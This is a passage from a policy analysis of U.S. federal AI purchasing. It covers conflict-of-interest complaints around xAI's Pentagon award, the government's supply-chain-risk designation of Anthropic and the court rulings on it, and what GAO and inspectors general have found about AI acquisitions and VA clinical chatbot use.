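Musk controlled xAI while he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort, as a special government employee until the end of May 2025. On February 5, 2025, a Senate subcommittee wrote to xAI about the advantage his two roles might give the company. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) called xAI's reply "blatantly, brazenly unresponsive and inadequate." The White House had said that Musk would recuse himself from any conflict, but his financial disclosure was confidential, so outsiders could not tell when he needed to recuse himself.

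In May, Reuters reported that DOGE was expanding its use of xAI's Grok to analyze government data, possibly in violation of conflict-of-interest law (Taylor and Ulmer, *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*). The Department of Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed its employees to use any particular product. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest statute, would apply if Musk had personally steered agencies toward Grok, but no public document shows that he did. Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff listed dozens of actions by Musk and his associates in *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), but acknowledged that not all of them were illegal.

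The Pentagon award came on July 14, about six weeks after Musk left. xAI announced the same day that it had joined the GSA schedule, according to Mathews (2025) in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Axios reported in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* that the company said this let every federal office buy its products.

Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on September 10. Her office's release, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether it had gone through a DOGE review. She also wanted to know how xAI's contract differed from the other three,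 according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, a news report on her website. (The headline refers to an episode in July 2025 in which Grok praised Hitler.)

Warren set a deadline of September 24. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department answers members of Congress directly (*Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*). No answer appears to be public. Warren wrote again in March 2026, after reports that the department had agreed to let Grok into classified systems despite concerns at GSA and the National Security Agency. She asked for the agreement and for the department's communications with Musk and xAI about it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

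The timing complaint is suggestive but does not show favoritism. According to the reports Warren cited, the department had not considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025. That left about four months for a proper selection, enough time for an OTA. But Musk was still in government for the first three of those months, so what he said to defense officials that spring matters more than what happened in July. If he discussed the award with them before he left, he may have violated section 208. After he left, 18 U.S.C. 207 barred him from lobbying the government about any specific contract he had worked on while in office.

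Musk and President Trump fell out publicly in early June, and Trump threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. The dispute makes presidential favor a less likely explanation for xAI's July award, but it is weak evidence of whether xAI got any help before June.

The evidence of political involvement is stronger on the GSA side. In August 2025 WIRED reported that the head of GSA's contracting arm had told staff, citing the White House, to get Grok back on the schedule as soon as possible. GSA announced the 42-cent Grok offer the next month. The reported instruction suggests that the White House wanted xAI to be available, but it is not evidence that anyone had a financial conflict. The schedule is open to any responsible company, so pressure may have sped up a listing that xAI could have got anyway. It is hard to call the price a favor to xAI, which was charging less than OpenAI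 or Google.

Musk returned to an official role in autumn 2026, when Hegseth named him to a panel on the future of warfare. Political Wire's *Elon Musk and His Conflicts of Interest Are Back* (2026) quotes the New York Times as writing that this brought "a raft of potential new conflicts of interest." Whether any becomes a real conflict depends on what the panel advises on and whether Musk has a waiver.

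### Officials with holdings in AI companies

The most serious complaint about an official concerns Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. In August 2026, Warren and three other Democrats asked the Pentagon's inspector general to review awards to companies with political ties. In their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), they cited a disclosure form showing that Michael held between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock. They wrote that he still held it when the department made the July 2025 award and later sold it for a $24 million profit under an order from the Office of Government Ethics.

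Michael's stake is well documented, but his profit is less certain because disclosure forms give values in wide bands. A profit of $24 million is about the highest figure consistent with the forms. If he reported the sale in the $5 million to $25 million band, he may have made as little as $4 million.

Michael violated section 208 only if he took part in choosing xAI, and the lawmakers do not show that he did. They describe him as responsible for the department's AI portfolio, but CDAO, which made the award, did not move under his office until August 2025. He could still have advised on the award. If he did without a waiver, the small size of the first payment, about $2 million, would not be a defense, and the $15,000 exemption would not apply because xAI was a private company.

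Michael's later dealings with Anthropic, an xAI competitor, raise a separate conflict-of-interest question about his xAI stock. He was the Pentagon's most aggressive public critic of Anthropic in early 2026, according to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026). If he had sold the stock before he began negotiating with Anthropic, he no longer had that conflict. If he had not, he would have needed to show either that the dispute could not affect xAI's value or that he had a waiver.

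A much weaker case involves Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary. He bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock on the day the company went public in June 2026, when it already owned xAI. The Army said he used an ordinary brokerage account, as any member of the public could, according to *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026). The purchase may look bad, but on those facts it is not a violation, because SpaceX had no Army contracts and the amount falls within the $15,000 exemption.

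The August letter also covers at least 15 defense companies, including SpaceX, backed by investment firms linked to the president's sons. The companies received $3.2 billion in federal awards after the firms became involved. Section 208 does not apply here, because the president is exempt and his adult sons' investments do not count as interests of the officials who made the awards. An official might still hesitate to rule against a company that the president's family partly owns. The inspector general had already declined four other requests from the same lawmakers.

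Past jobs raise fewer legal problems than current holdings. Greg Barbaccia, who was federal chief information officer during the first OneGov offers, had worked at Palantir for about ten years, but he had left too long ago for the one-year rule on former employers to apply. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, kept some technology investments under waivers that the White House published in 2025. The waivers allowed him to work on AI policy lawfully, within their terms. They also showed the public what he owned and why the White House thought it acceptable, information the public does not have about Musk.

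### Executives in the Army Reserve and political donations

On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to advise it part-time. They were Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the startup Thinking Machines. Three days later, the Defense Department announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

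The commission is unlikely to have caused the award, because the department must have been negotiating with OpenAI well before the ceremony, and because CDAO, not the Army, made the award. The Army said that the four would not work on projects that could benefit their employers. Section 208 would also make this a legal duty, because reserve officers on training duty legally count as special government employees.

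General advice poses the greater risk. An executive who tells the Army to use more AI agents isn't recommending a particular contract, so section 208 probably doesn't apply, but a company that sells agents would benefit. The executive may also learn what the Army plans to buy before competitors do. That resembles an organizational conflict of interest, and whether the Army controls it depends on how it enforces the separation.

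AI executives have also given large sums to the president's causes. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to the inaugural fund. In September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Companies with federal contracts may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or political committees, but their executives may give their own money. To prove bribery, a prosecutor would have to show that the donor gave the money in exchange for an official act.

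No public evidence shows such an exchange. Brockman's gift came after both OpenAI's Pentagon award and its one-dollar offer, so it cannot have bought either unless someone had promised it earlier. The gift came before OpenAI's agreement on classified work in February 2026. Google and Anthropic received the same ceiling on their Pentagon awards as OpenAI and xAI without a comparable gift from their leaders. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors AI regulation. This may have irritated the White House, but Anthropic's contract dispute is enough to explain what happened two weeks later.

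### Withdrawing access from Anthropic

An agency that wants to bar a company from federal contracts normally uses debarment, in which it notifies the company, considers the company's response and explains its decision in writing. The government did not use this process for Anthropic.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, Anthropic received notice by email the next day, and on March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Civilian departments had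 therefore cut off their staff's access before the Pentagon completed its determination.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Government action | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | District court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin blocked it on March 26 |
| Designation under a defense supply-chain law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Same | Lin struck it down on August 27 |
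| Hegseth's directive for a boycott by military contractors | Same | Lin struck it down on August 27 |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Two of three judges upheld it on September 25 |

The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. Lin doubted that its security concerns were sincere, partly because the government was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). One reported user was the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department. The appeals court majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain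 risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals ruling makes it easier for an agency to exclude a supplier after a disagreement over contract terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their status. CCIA represents companies that want government business, but its concern is reasonable. Most people would take "supply chain risk" to mean sabotage or foreign control, and a company can't easily prepare for a category that also covers its negotiating position.

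Civilian agencies returned to Anthropic soon after Lin blocked the president's order. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through Carahsoft in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it. HHS later proposed to buy Claude without competition. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together." The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk. GSA announced its new discount on Claude in October, a month after the Pentagon's victory in court.

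The split suggests that civilian agencies had stopped using Claude because of the president's order, not because they had found a problem with it. Withdrawing had also cost those agencies little, since an agency that cancels a one-dollar promotional order owes the supplier almost nothing. The burden falls on the employees who lose their work.

A company with an OTA may have even less protection. Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the law on contract disputes does not cover OTAs, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. Exclusion can also hurt a company's other sales. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that others might avoid the company "for fear of becoming the administration's next target."

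### Whether equal terms rule out favoritism

The best defense of the 2025 Pentagon awards is that four competing companies received the same ceiling, as Breaking Defense reported in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The department also probably committed the same initial amount to OpenAI and xAI. An official trying to enrich Musk would have had little reason to give his rivals as much. Anthropic's award also suggests that political loyalty was not a condition in July 2025.

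However, equal terms do not show that the department chose the companies fairly. Critics say xAI should not have been on the list, and giving it the same amount as better-established rivals could itself be a favor. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and many smaller companies did not receive one of these awards, and the public record does not show which of them applied or how CDAO ranked them.

Equal contract ceilings can also hide unequal spending, since CDAO could give one company $2 million of work and another $150 million under identical agreements. The defense against a charge of favoritism is stronger for OneGov, because GSA publicly invited other developers to make offers and several did. But Anthropic lost its place in a day despite accepting terms much like everyone else's, so equal terms do little to protect a company from later exclusion.

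### Records that would settle the complaints

The government already has most of the evidence needed to resolve these complaints.

| Question | Record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Did xAI win its place fairly? | CDAO's request, applicant list and written evaluations | Whether xAI met the announced criteria, and who lost |
| Did Musk help xAI while in office? | Messages, calendars and any DOGE review from March to May 2025 | Whether he took part in the decision |
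| Did Michael have a conflict? | Recusal notices, waivers and the date he sold his stock | Whether he worked on xAI or Anthropic matters while he held it |
| Did the Army keep its executives separate? | Their assignments and recusal agreements | Whether they advised on purchases from their employers |
| Did equal ceilings lead to equal treatment? | Obligations under each agreement, including classified totals | Which companies received the work |

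The waivers should be the easiest records to get, because section 208 requires agencies to release them. If an agency replied that no waiver existed, that would mean the official had been required to stay out of the matter. The selection records will be harder to get. Federal law lets the Defense Department withhold companies' OTA proposals from public records requests for five years, which would keep xAI's proposal unavailable until about 2030. The department's own evaluations do not get that automatic protection, but officials often withhold them as internal deliberations.

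Congress and the inspector general can see all of these records without waiting. Warren requested some of them in her letters, but a single senator in the minority cannot compel an answer. A committee could subpoena them, and the inspector general could review the files without publishing the companies' secrets.

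## What federal auditors have found about AI purchases

No federal auditor appears to have published an assessment of the one-dollar offers or of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers. Auditors have examined earlier AI purchases, prices on the GSA schedule, and how staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use chatbots. They found that agencies often struggled to predict what AI would cost, signed contracts with weak terms on data and testing, and did not record what they had learned.

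### What auditors can and cannot do

GAO and the inspectors general can examine records, interview officials and publish recommendations, but they cannot cancel a contract, change a price or force an agency to take their advice. GAO's audits are separate from its rulings on bid protests such as Ask Sage's.

GSA's Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG) has a more direct influence on prices. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* set aside time for about 15 pre-award audits of schedule contracts. These audits help contracting officers judge whether a price is reasonable. The office also helps the Justice Department with False Claims Act cases against companies accused of cheating the government, which produced more than $119 million in settlements over five years. Both tools mainly help against overcharging, so they mattered little when the price was one dollar. They suit the new token prices better,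 because agencies now pay a percentage of a standard price that the developer sets.

Auditors also depend on agencies for records. In September 2026 GAO finished an 18-month audit of how DOGE had handled data at six agencies. Four gave incomplete information, and VA and the Small Business Administration did not engage with GAO, according to Bracken (2026), *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*. DiMolfetta (2026), *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reported that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate and that GAO could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access. VA had cooperated with GAO's review of AI purchases a few months earlier, so whether an agency cooperates may depend on the subject of the audit.

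Leadership changes could also weaken oversight. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense Department and VA. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as head of GAO ended in December 2025, and a contest over its leadership followed in 2026. Auditors who fear for their jobs may avoid programs that the White House promotes, and outsiders can't easily tell when that happens. VA's inspectors nevertheless published a sharply critical report on chatbots in June 2026.

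### GAO's review of 13 AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, is the broadest audit so far. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), GSA and VA. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at those agencies and at the Commerce Department. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so its findings can't be used to estimate how common a problem is across the government. It sorted the officials' most frequent complaints into six areas and confirmed that all five agencies had experienced problems in each.

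| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | A VA team buying AI for benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier |
| Weak rights to data | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share AI damage assessments with state partners |
| Slow purchasing | VA leaders said a standard contract can take two years to award |
| Vague requirements | Maven, a military program that finds possible targets in images, could not hold suppliers to weekly deliverables |
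| Difficulty testing | Officials at the government's standards institute said no well-defined universal AI tests exist |
| Unpredictable cost | The Army received proposals of about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year for AI licenses |

Licensing fees across the Army's planned fleet would have exceeded $500 million a year, on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and began looking for cheaper terms, which it could still do because it had not yet committed to the product.

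Another FEMA purchase was more like a OneGov order. FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so the agency used an existing one, but officials said they then could not require the supplier to test the product after the award. An agency that orders a chatbot from the GSA schedule also saves time, but may likewise have to accept terms that someone else negotiated.

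Sometimes the supplier, not the agency, proposed the AI. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not requested. GAO accepted that agencies can get new features faster this way, but warned that buying AI without contract terms for it carries a greater risk of unexpected costs and "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

### Lessons that nobody recorded

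GAO's recommendations address a narrower problem than the six in the table. OMB's purchasing memo tells agencies to share what they learn through an online repository that GSA runs, but none of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to collect those lessons.

VA, for example, tried a system that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. It dropped the system in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. Officials never documented the lessons, although they could have helped with VA's several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff told a supplier that its damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings, but kept no record for colleagues using the same contract elsewhere. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both that system and the disaster-planning tool, which makes it more likely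 that the knowledge will be lost when the people who worked on them leave.

GAO asked each agency to require officials to collect lessons, including contract clauses that worked, and submit them to the repository. All four agencies agreed, and DHS promised to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO lists all four recommendations as open, which means it has not confirmed that the agencies acted, though they may have done some of the work already.

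The repository is a modest remedy because it can help contracting officers copy a good data-rights clause but can't provide data scientists or change contracts already signed. GAO reasoned that OMB's memo already covers the six problems and that agencies now have to carry it out. The memo is an improvement on the situation in December 2023, when GAO found no government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire AI and made 35 recommendations on AI to federal agencies.

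GAO described OneGov and the $200 million Pentagon agreements but did not assess whether either was a good deal. It thought it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best. In GAO's report, GSA officials said they preferred usage-based pricing for USAi because they did not expect most employees to use it extensively. Yet GSA's estimate of OneGov's AI savings works out at about $400 for every employee with access. If most employees would use a chatbot only lightly, agencies would probably not have paid that much for all of them.

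### Audits of AI at the Defense Department

In a June 2023 report, two years before the 2025 agreements, GAO concluded that the Defense Department needed department-wide guidance on buying AI. GAO had asked 13 companies how they successfully acquire AI, and it found that parts of the department had written or planned their own informal guides, as Airforce Technology reported. Some of that material was sound, such as the advice in the Tradewinds marketplace's guides to consider intellectual property and data rights when negotiating.

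The department had already assigned some of this work to the CDAO. A June 2022 strategy called for a toolkit with standard contract language on testing, monitoring and data rights. According to GAO, the toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025, so the CDAO had signed its four frontier AI agreements before finishing it.

Before that, the Defense Department's inspector general had planned to review the CDAO's purchases as well as its policies. But DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) covered only basic policy documents, because the evaluators found that these were long overdue. A directive setting out the CDAO's responsibilities had been due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

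The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it closed one of them by supplying a finished plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The recommendation to issue the overdue policy was still open when the report came out in November 2024. DoD OIG said it would consider a later evaluation of the CDAO's purchases. The CDAO made its largest frontier AI awards eight months after the report, but no such evaluation appears to be public.

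In October 2026 GAO reported on whether military AI projects follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. It surveyed 10 parts of the department about one project each. Respondents for four projects said that none of the requirements matched those principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The projects included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

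Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and a project can be safe without using the official vocabulary. The monitoring answers are more worrying, because if the people responsible for a project don't know whether anyone will check its outputs, the contract probably doesn't clearly require the supplier to help with those checks.

### Chatbots in VA clinics

The most detailed audit of everyday chatbot use is VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA lets staff use two general chatbots with patient information, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Between October 2025 and February 2026, pausing for the government shutdown, inspectors interviewed leaders, read internal documents and examined an app in which staff shared prompts. Of the 135 prompts in the app, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing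 clinical notes.

VA already had a specialized product, Ambient AI Scribe, that listens to appointments and drafts notes. VA classified the Scribe as high-impact under OMB's rules, which required testing, monitoring and human oversight. It did not classify the chatbots that way, although clinicians were using them for much the same job. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike search engines, write new text that can end up in a patient's record.

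Both VA and the inspectors could cite the same OMB memo, which tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy but also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. One VA leader said the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors have the stronger argument, because OMB defines high-impact AI by how an agency uses it, and VA's decision on the Scribe shows that it considered drafting clinical notes risky.

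The inspectors cited a published study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination (false statement) rate of 1.5 percent. Of those false statements, 44 percent were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, which gives a rate of about 0.7 percent for serious false statements. The inspectors did not measure the rate for VA's own chatbots, which could be higher or lower depending on the model and the prompt.

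The inspectors also searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI and VA could not tell which records a chatbot had helped to write.

VA OIG's preliminary memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned of the risk to patients in January. VA responded by adding patient safety staff to an AI committee and planning a reporting category for AI errors. The full report in June recommended that VA define which clinical uses it permits, consider extending the Scribe's safeguards to chatbots, and train staff to report AI-related problems. VA agreed to the first recommendation "in principle" and to the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. OMB's deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI was April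 2026, so if these uses are high-impact, VA's target is about a year late.

Like VA, the Small Business Administration has had difficulty classifying its AI uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general told it to classify high-impact uses better, set up an AI governance board and write a generative AI strategy.

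### GSA's prices and the OneGov audit

GSA OIG planned to audit OneGov in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. The audit would examine whether GSA has measurable targets for the program and "accurately calculates reported savings estimates". The accuracy of those estimates is the main uncertainty about the $1.4 billion claim. GSA OIG's list of recent reports, which runs to November 10, 2026, includes nothing on OneGov or USAi. The audit may still be under way, or the office may have postponed it, since its plans can change during the year. Meanwhile, GSA kept publishing larger savings figures, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026).

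The General Services Administration's Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG) has published several audits of ordinary schedule prices. In its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), the deputy inspector general wrote that agencies risk overpaying because prices for schedule products vary so much. The audit behind that warning analyzed sales in four high-demand categories from April 2023 through March 2024, according to iQuasar's *OIG Audit Highlights Price Gaps in GSA MAS Program*. Jamison's *GSA Watchdog Flags FAS Product Data Gaps Affecting Price Systems* (2026) reports that a later audit found that inconsistent manufacturer names and part numbers make prices hard to compare.

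A third audit covered the program through which contractors report what agencies paid. The program began in 2016, and after nine years it had "yet to accomplish its intended purpose", according to FedScoop's *GSA’s newly expanded acquisition data reporting program is riddled with ‘shortcomings’*. The auditors found that the data was poor and little used in setting prices.

These problems are probably less severe for frontier models, because a few developers sell them under recognizable names. But the reporting program is one of the few ways GSA could check what agencies pay per token. If GSA hasn't learned to use such data for simpler products, it may struggle to do so for AI, where suppliers change their models and prices every few months.

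### Problems that recur, and how old the evidence is

Poor cost information is the most common problem auditors have found. It appears in the 13 purchases GAO reviewed, in GSA's price data, and in GAO's study of other transaction agreements, where the Defense Department could not say how many prototypes led to production. GAO lists both recommendations from that study as open. GAO's earlier work on software licenses also found that agencies couldn't reliably track what they had bought.

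Auditors report a shortage of skilled staff almost as often. GAO reported that VA had trouble hiring AI workers, finding enough money and technical resources, and acquiring generative AI tools. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office was also short of staff. An agency that buys a finished chatbot needs fewer engineers, but it still needs someone who can judge whether the chatbot works.

GSA's October 2026 contract clause may fix some of the weak data terms in new purchases. Most of the audit evidence is too old to show whether the clause or OneGov has helped.

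| Audit | Period of the evidence | Overlaps with the one-dollar offers? |
|---|---|---|
| DoD OIG on the CDAO | To mid-2024 | No |
| GSA OIG on schedule price differences | April 2023 to March 2024 | No |
| GAO on AI purchases | Contracts from September 2018 to February 2025; interviews later | Describes them without assessing them |
| VA OIG on chatbots | October 2025 to February 2026 | In time, but it covers safety, not prices |

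### Questions no auditor has answered

Auditors have not published answers to several questions about the newer deals:

- how many employees regularly use the OneGov products, as opposed to having access to them;
- whether agencies' orders included the terms that OMB requires;
- how much it costs an agency to change suppliers, and whether HHS really had no alternative to Claude;
- how the CDAO chose its four developers and how much money each has received;
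- whether agencies can keep token spending within their budgets.

An agency's own inspector general could answer most of these questions for that agency, while GAO is better placed to compare agencies. The Defense Department's inspector general has other urgent work. In November 2026, days after the Pentagon failed its ninth audit in a row, the office ranked eliminating fraud and achieving a clean financial audit among the department's most pressing challenges (Sampson, 2026, *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities*).

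The timing of an audit may matter as much as the auditor's authority. GAO took 18 months to review AI purchases. A review of token pricing that started in October 2026 and took as long would come out in about April 2028, eight months before OpenAI's discount ends. VA's inspectors issued a preliminary warning after three months, and VA began making changes before the full report came out. A similar early memorandum on token spending could reach agencies while they still had most of a year's budget left.
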